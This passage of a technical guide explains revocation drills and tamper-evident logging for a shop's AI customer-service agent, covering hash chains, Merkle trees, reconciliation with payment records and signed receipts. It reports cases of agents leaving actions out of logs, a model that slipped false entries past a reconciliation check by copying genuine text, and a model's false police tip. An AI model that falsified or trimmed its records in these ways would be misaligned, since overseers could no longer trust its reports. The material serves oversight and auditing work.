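5. Keep sending marked calls, and make both the agent program and the sub-agent try to renew their tokens. Continue until well after the promised lag and the longest queue delay have passed.
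6. Count the effects at the tools. For each gateway, find the last marked call that it admitted. The slowest gateway gives the revocation lag for the whole system.
7. Repeat the test with one gateway cut off from status updates, then reconnect it and check that it still refuses the old credential.
8. Issue a new credential, and confirm that it works at every gateway while the old one still fails.

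The test credential needs a higher rate limit than the agent's. One call a second to each of four gateways makes 240 calls a minute, and a limit of 30 a minute would block most of them. The tester could mistake those refusals for a successful cut-off. The rate limiter returns error 429, so only refusals with error 401 count towards the result.

The operator should run the drill at least ten times. With a 15-second cache, each gateway's lag depends on the age of its stored answer when the order arrives, so a single run might show a lag of six seconds by luck. Ten runs on four gateways give 40 measurements, and the longest lag should be close to the true maximum.

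For the shop, which promises a cut-off within 20 seconds, the drill passes only if it meets all these criteria:

| Item | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Gateways | Every gateway on the list refuses the marked calls with error 401 within 20 seconds of the order |
| Tools | No marked call sent more than 20 seconds after the order takes effect |
| Refunds under way | The payment company's records show whether each of the three went through |
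| Queued emails | None of the ten reaches the mailbox |
| Sub-agent | The gateways refuse its calls within 20 seconds, and it can't obtain a new token |
| Other agents | All of them keep their access throughout |
| Disconnected gateway | It refuses all calls once its stored answers expire, and nobody receives a report that the revocation is complete before then |
| Restored access | The new credential works at every gateway, and the old one still fails |

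If evidence for any item is missing, the result for that item is "unknown", and the drill hasn't passed. A gateway that sends no data may be switched off, or it may be admitting every call.

Suppose three gateways stop within 14 seconds and the fourth takes 43. The shop's revocation lag is then 43 seconds, not the average, because an agent could be sending its calls through the slowest gateway. That is 23 seconds longer than the shop had assumed, enough for about 12 more calls, worth up to $600 in refunds. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* calls for people to step in when a revocation exceeds its declared limit. After a failed drill, the shop should fix the slow gateway or recalculate its possible losses with the measured lag.

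The shop should repeat the drill after any change to its gateways, caches, queues or token settings, and log each result with a list of the gateways tested. Even if the last report shows no failures, it does not cover gateways added since the drill.

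## Keeping records that show tampering

Once the agent has stopped, the shop has to find out which customers the agent refunded and whose records it sent to strangers. The rate limiter handled every call, but its token bucket can't provide this information because it refills within 20 seconds of the last call. By 12:12:40 the bucket holds ten tokens again, as it would if the agent had made no calls all day.

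### What a rate counter holds

A fixed-window counter stores a credential, a window and a number:

```
credential: service-agent-1    window: 12:05    count: 30
```

The 30 calls could be refunds, record lookups, emails or a mixture. The counter doesn't show which customers they affected, how much the agent paid out, what order the calls came in or whether any of them succeeded. The order can matter because an email to a stranger can leak a customer's record only if the agent looked up the record before sending it.

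Even the count may be missing or wrong. The gateway discards each count soon after its window ends, and restarts or simultaneous calls can leave it too low. Some limiters also count refused calls, so an agent that attempted 300 calls and got 30 through may have a count of 300. Anyone who can write to the database can change a count from 30 to 3 with one command, and the counter keeps no record of the old value.

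None of this stops a rate limiter from deciding whether to admit the next call. An operator can also keep a running total that never resets and compare it with the log. If the total is 380 admitted calls and the log lists 377, one of them is wrong, but the total can't show which three calls are missing.

### What an account needs

A reliable account of the agent's actions needs four properties:

| Property | Meaning | What the shop can't tell without it |
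|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The log contains every call | Whether the agent issued refunds that the log doesn't list |
| Order | The log shows the sequence of calls | Whether the agent read a customer's record before it emailed a stranger |
| Integrity | Every entry is as the gateway wrote it | Whether someone changed a $50 refund to $5 |
| Attribution | Each entry identifies the agent and the person or job it acted for | Which of the five agents issued a refund |

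A log that no one has altered can still be missing events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a distinction from financial auditing, where checking that the recorded events happened is separate from checking that every event was recorded.

A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect changes but doesn't prevent them. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. The shop can send its log to write-once storage under a separate account, and also make the log tamper-evident in case someone gets around the storage rules.

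### A hash chain of three refunds

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short number, called its hash. With a good hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find different data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry and the previous hash, so it depends on everything logged up to that point.

A toy hash function shows how this works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the order number and the refund in dollars, and keep the last three digits. Suppose the gateway logs three refunds:

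| Entry | Order | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4101 | $40 | 7 × 0 + 4101 + 40 = 4141 | 141 |
| 2 | 4102 | $50 | 7 × 141 + 4102 + 50 = 5139 | 139 |
| 3 | 4103 | $35 | 7 × 139 + 4103 + 35 = 5111 | 111 |

An employee later changes the second refund to $5 to hide a loss. A checker who repeats the calculation for entry 2 gets 5094, which gives a hash of 094. The log has 139, so the check fails.

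If the employee also replaces 139 with 094, entry 2 passes. But entry 3 fails, because 7 × 94 + 4103 + 35 = 4796, which gives 796, and the log has 111. Removing entry 2 or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

Anyone could defeat the toy version by adjusting another number until the last three digits matched. SHA-256's 256-bit hashes rule that out. Real chains also cover more information. For example, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, specifies that each hash covers the time of the action and the agent's identifier, and that every record has a serial number.

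A program has to add entries to a chain one at a time, because each hash is computed from the one before it. The shop's four copies of the gateway don't have to wait for each other if each keeps its own chain, but working out the order of calls in different chains then depends on how closely the gateways' clocks agree.

### Cutting off the end or rebuilding the chain

The employee has two better options. One is to delete entry 3, which leaves two entries that form a valid chain ending in 139. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, explains that a checker can't distinguish a log with its end cut off from one that was always that short.

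The other is to change the refund and recalculate every later hash, so that the chain reads 141, 094, 796 and all the checks pass. Anyone who controls the program that writes the log can do this.

The shop can address this by regularly giving an outside party the latest hash and the number of entries. If the shop's auditor holds the note "3 entries, 111", a log with two entries doesn't match it, and neither does one whose last hash is 796. The auditor learns nothing about the customers from the hash. Entries added since the last note can still be changed without detection, a limit that *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) acknowledges for its own checkpoints. If the shop sends a note every minute, these entries cover at most 40 of the agent's admitted calls, because the rate limit allows no more.

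In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested each layer of such a system by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed every edit and deletion except those of the final entry. It never exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two valid versions of the log and shows them to different people. Hashes published on a blockchain exposed all ten forks. The complete system added about 48 microseconds per entry, which is negligible compared with the time a refund request takes.

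A perfect detection rate can depend on which attacks the testers tried. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a chain computed with a secret key exposed all 500 attempts to tamper with it. But none of those attempts removed the last entry, and the attacker never had the key.

Instead of an auditor, the outside party can be a trusted timestamping service, a public append-only log or a blockchain, according to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026). Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one hash for every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They consider a chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a public blockchain worth using when organisations in a dispute haven't agreed beforehand on a neutral party.

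### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey's method protects old entries even if an attacker takes over the machine that writes them. Applied to the shop's gateway, it works as follows:

1. The gateway and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key.
2. For each entry, the gateway uses the current key to calculate an authentication code over the chain so far.
3. The gateway then replaces the key with the key's own hash and destroys the old one.

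An attacker who breaks into the gateway at 12:12 finds only the current key. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the attacker can't recover the keys for earlier entries or forge their codes. The trusted machine still has the starting key and can calculate every later one, so it can check the whole log.

The attacker can still delete old entries but can't replace them with valid ones, so the trusted machine will detect the gap when it next receives the log. Entries written after 12:12 have no protection, since the attacker has the current key and can make the gateway log anything. Schneier and Kelsey therefore treat the method as a substitute for a constant connection. A gateway that can send each entry to the trusted machine immediately doesn't need the method.

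### Merkle trees

To check one entry against a hash chain, the checker has to receive all the entries or their hashes and recalculate the chain. This is easy for the shop, whose agent can make at most about 43,200 calls a day, but it becomes a burden when the log is very large or when an outsider should see only one entry.

A Merkle tree solves both problems. Suppose a log has eight entries. The gateway hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one. The final hash, called the root, depends on every entry.

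To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the gateway sends it with three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker combines them with the entry's own hash step by step and compares the result with the published root. This proof, called an inclusion proof, needs one more hash each time the log doubles in size, so 20 hashes are enough for about a million entries, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

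A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains the old one unchanged. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight, the gateway sends the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines it with the saved root and should get the new root. If someone has altered any of the first four entries, the result won't match the new root.

Crosby and Wallach (2009) showed in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* how to produce both kinds of proof for a log that keeps growing. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was present, where a traditional hash chain might need 800 megabytes. According to Nordberg's *Auditable logs?* (2014), Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of tree.

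The proofs expose tampering only if people ask for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an untrusted logger who knows that nobody will check an entry can alter it without being caught, so a log without frequent audits isn't tamper-evident. Auditors also have to compare the roots they have received, or the operator could show each of them a different log.

### False and missing entries in a valid log

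All these methods protect an entry only after the gateway has written it. If the gateway never logs a call, the chain has no gap, and if it logs a refund that never happened, the false entry gets a valid hash.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can pass its check even when the program keeping the log writes it falsely. They added a hash chain to the log that the program of aider, a coding agent, keeps of its own activity, then made the program log falsely. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but a separate record outside the program revealed the false logging in every run.

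Ordinary agent software can also leave events out of its logs. When a model sends several tool calls at once, the unmodified coding agent SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its logs were missing tool calls that the model had made. Dai and colleagues also used language models to inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

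Careful reading doesn't make up for this. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked readers to identify the altered copies. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the genuine ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the genuine ones.

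### Comparing the log with the tools' own records

The shop can find false and missing entries in the gateway's log by comparing it with records the gateway doesn't write, such as the payment company's list of refunds and the mail provider's delivery records. Accountants call this reconciliation. The shop has to check in both directions, to find refunds missing from the log as well as logged refunds that never happened.

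Suppose nobody has altered the three refunds logged above and all the hashes are correct. The payment company's list for the same period differs:

| Order | Gateway's log | Payment company's list |
|---|---|---|
| 4101 | $40 | $40 |
| 4102 | $50 | $50 |
| 4103 | $35 | No refund |
| 4150 | No entry | $35 |

Both lists contain three refunds worth $125, so comparing counts or totals would find nothing wrong. A line-by-line comparison finds two mismatches.

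An employee may have issued the refund on order 4150 by hand, someone may have used the gateway's key from another machine, or the log may have lost the entry. The payment company's records show that the request used the gateway's key and came from the network address of the shop's fourth gateway. Employees have their own logins, so the shop examines that gateway and finds that an update switched off its logging. Other refunds are probably missing from the log too, and the shop has to use the payment company's list to find them.

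The refund on order 4103 failed because the customer's card account had closed. The gateway had logged a success when it sent the request, without waiting for the reply, and the hash chain preserved that false entry.

The available records can't always resolve a mismatch. In an example from Zhao, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. A person may have used the account, so nobody can attribute the fourth email to the agent until another record identifies the sender. Zhao also proves, under stated assumptions, that an agent's own records can never establish that all its actions followed a policy, because the agent may have left out a violation. It is easier to disprove such a claim. If a shop says that every refund followed a complaint, one authenticated refund and a complete list of complaints, with no complaint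 for that refund, would disprove it.

Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison on logs from 84 runs with GPT-5.5. They recorded the traffic between the agent program and the model and the processes the program started, and they fixed the comparison rules before the first run. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs, though it found real omissions in 15 of those logs. The tests covered short coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method works on months of refunds.

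The researchers then let a model that knew the rules try to add false entries. Newly written text never passed, but copies of genuine sentences passed in all 35 attempts, because the rules only required the outside record to contain the same text. After the researchers changed the rules so that each outside item could match only one log entry, the model failed in all 50 attempts of the next round. The shop needs the same restriction, or a single real payment could match two logged refunds.

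Matching the gateway's records to the payment company's is much easier if the gateway sends a unique identifier with each request and the payment company stores it. The payment company's list is strong evidence because the shop can't edit it. A mail server's log is weaker evidence if the gateway's administrators also run the mail server, since one dishonest administrator could alter both records.

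### Signed receipts

Some services do not give customers a record they can compare with their own. Several recent proposals would produce signed receipts for agents' actions, differing mainly in who signs them.

In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives a call creates a receipt with the type of action, the result and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public Merkle log. The owner can then collect the receipts without trusting the agent or the company that runs it.

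Figuera timed the system on a laptop with a simulated public log. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking a single one took 0.28. Checking receipts in large batches took 0.32 milliseconds each, or about 32 seconds for 100,000. These figures exclude the time needed to send receipts over a network, and the tests measured only speed, not whether the system catches a dishonest agent. According to Figuera's comparison table, none of seven other systems has the receiving service sign. But Figuera writes in the same paper that one of them, Signet, lets the tool server sign its responses with its own key, so the design is less unusual than the table suggests.

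Figuera acknowledges that an action leaves no receipt if it involves no participating service. The public log might also return only ten valid receipts out of twenty, and the owner would have no sign that the other ten were missing. The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. No service had adopted the system when Figuera described it in May 2026.

Other proposals put the signature closer to the agent. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call. The receipt can catch a model that reports five search results when the tool returned three, but not an operator who controls that program. Emirdag has the operator sign each record and an independent custodian store it. The custodian can prove that nobody has changed a record since it arrived, and serial numbers reveal gaps in the records, but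 the operator still decides which actions to record.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and the tool each write their own records with a shared identifier. An auditor could then trace a refund from the customer's complaint to the payment and compare the three sets of records. This proposal is also an early IETF draft.

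### What to record

IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft on how agents should log in and obtain permission, requires tamper-evident logs that record at least the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision, the time, a request identifier and the cause of any revocation. Zhao points out that this list omits the arguments of the tool call. A log that met the minimum could therefore show that the agent sent an email but not who received it.

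The shop's gateway could write these entries:

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| A call arrives | Serial number, time, request identifier, credential identifier, agent, person or job it acts for, tool and arguments |
| The gateway decides | Whether it admitted the call, the reason for any refusal, the version of the rules and any human approval |
| The tool replies | Time, result or error, and the tool's own reference number |
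| Someone uses the switch | Who or what gave the order, the time, the credential, its old and new status, the reason and the alert behind it |
| The cut-off takes effect | When each gateway started refusing calls, and the last call it admitted |
| The incident ends | What happened to each item of in-flight work, who restored access and why |

Logging the request and the reply separately prevents the mistake with order 4103. If the gateway crashes between the two, the unanswered request shows which refund to check. The gateway should write the request to the log before it forwards the call, and refuse the call if that write fails. Otherwise an attacker could fill the log's disk and then act without leaving a record.

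The log should identify the credential without containing the key or token, because anyone who read the log could then use that key or token. The agent should have no access to the log, as the US agencies' incident practices also recommend.

Records with separate fields are much easier to search than free text. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check that had evaluated a harmful action. A text search returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search of the relevant field returned only that entry.

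Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. A July 2026 amendment confirmed the postponement mentioned earlier, so this duty begins on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to Zhao. The article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute, so complying with it doesn't guarantee a useful log.

### Protecting private data

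A complete log of a customer-service agent can become a second copy of the customer database. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that such logs can retain sensitive content, and calls for operators to control access, record as little data as possible and limit how long they keep it.

The shop can record which customer records the agent read without copying their contents. Emirdag suggests storing a hash of a private value, rather than the value itself, where the log needs proof of it. This works poorly for easily guessed values. A refund of up to $50 has only 5,000 possible amounts in whole cents, and anyone could hash them all and find the match. Adding a long random number to the value before hashing it prevents this, if the shop keeps that number secret.

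Details that investigators will need, such as email addresses, can go into the log in encrypted form. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each entry its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read only three entries out of a thousand.

Encryption also lets the shop erase personal data from a log that nobody may edit. If the shop destroys the key, the entry stays in the chain but nobody can read it. The chain should cover the encrypted entry, as in Schneier and Kelsey's design, so that a checker can still verify the chain after the key is destroyed. In Bindschaedler's system, destroying one entry's key isn't enough, because anyone with the key for the whole batch can recalculate it. A separate random key for each customer would avoid the problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying a key counts as erasure under European privacy law depends on the circumstances.

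The shop also has to decide when to delete logs. Early deletion protects customers but can destroy evidence before anyone looks for it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false police tip, and a company that kept logs for 30 days would have deleted them by then.
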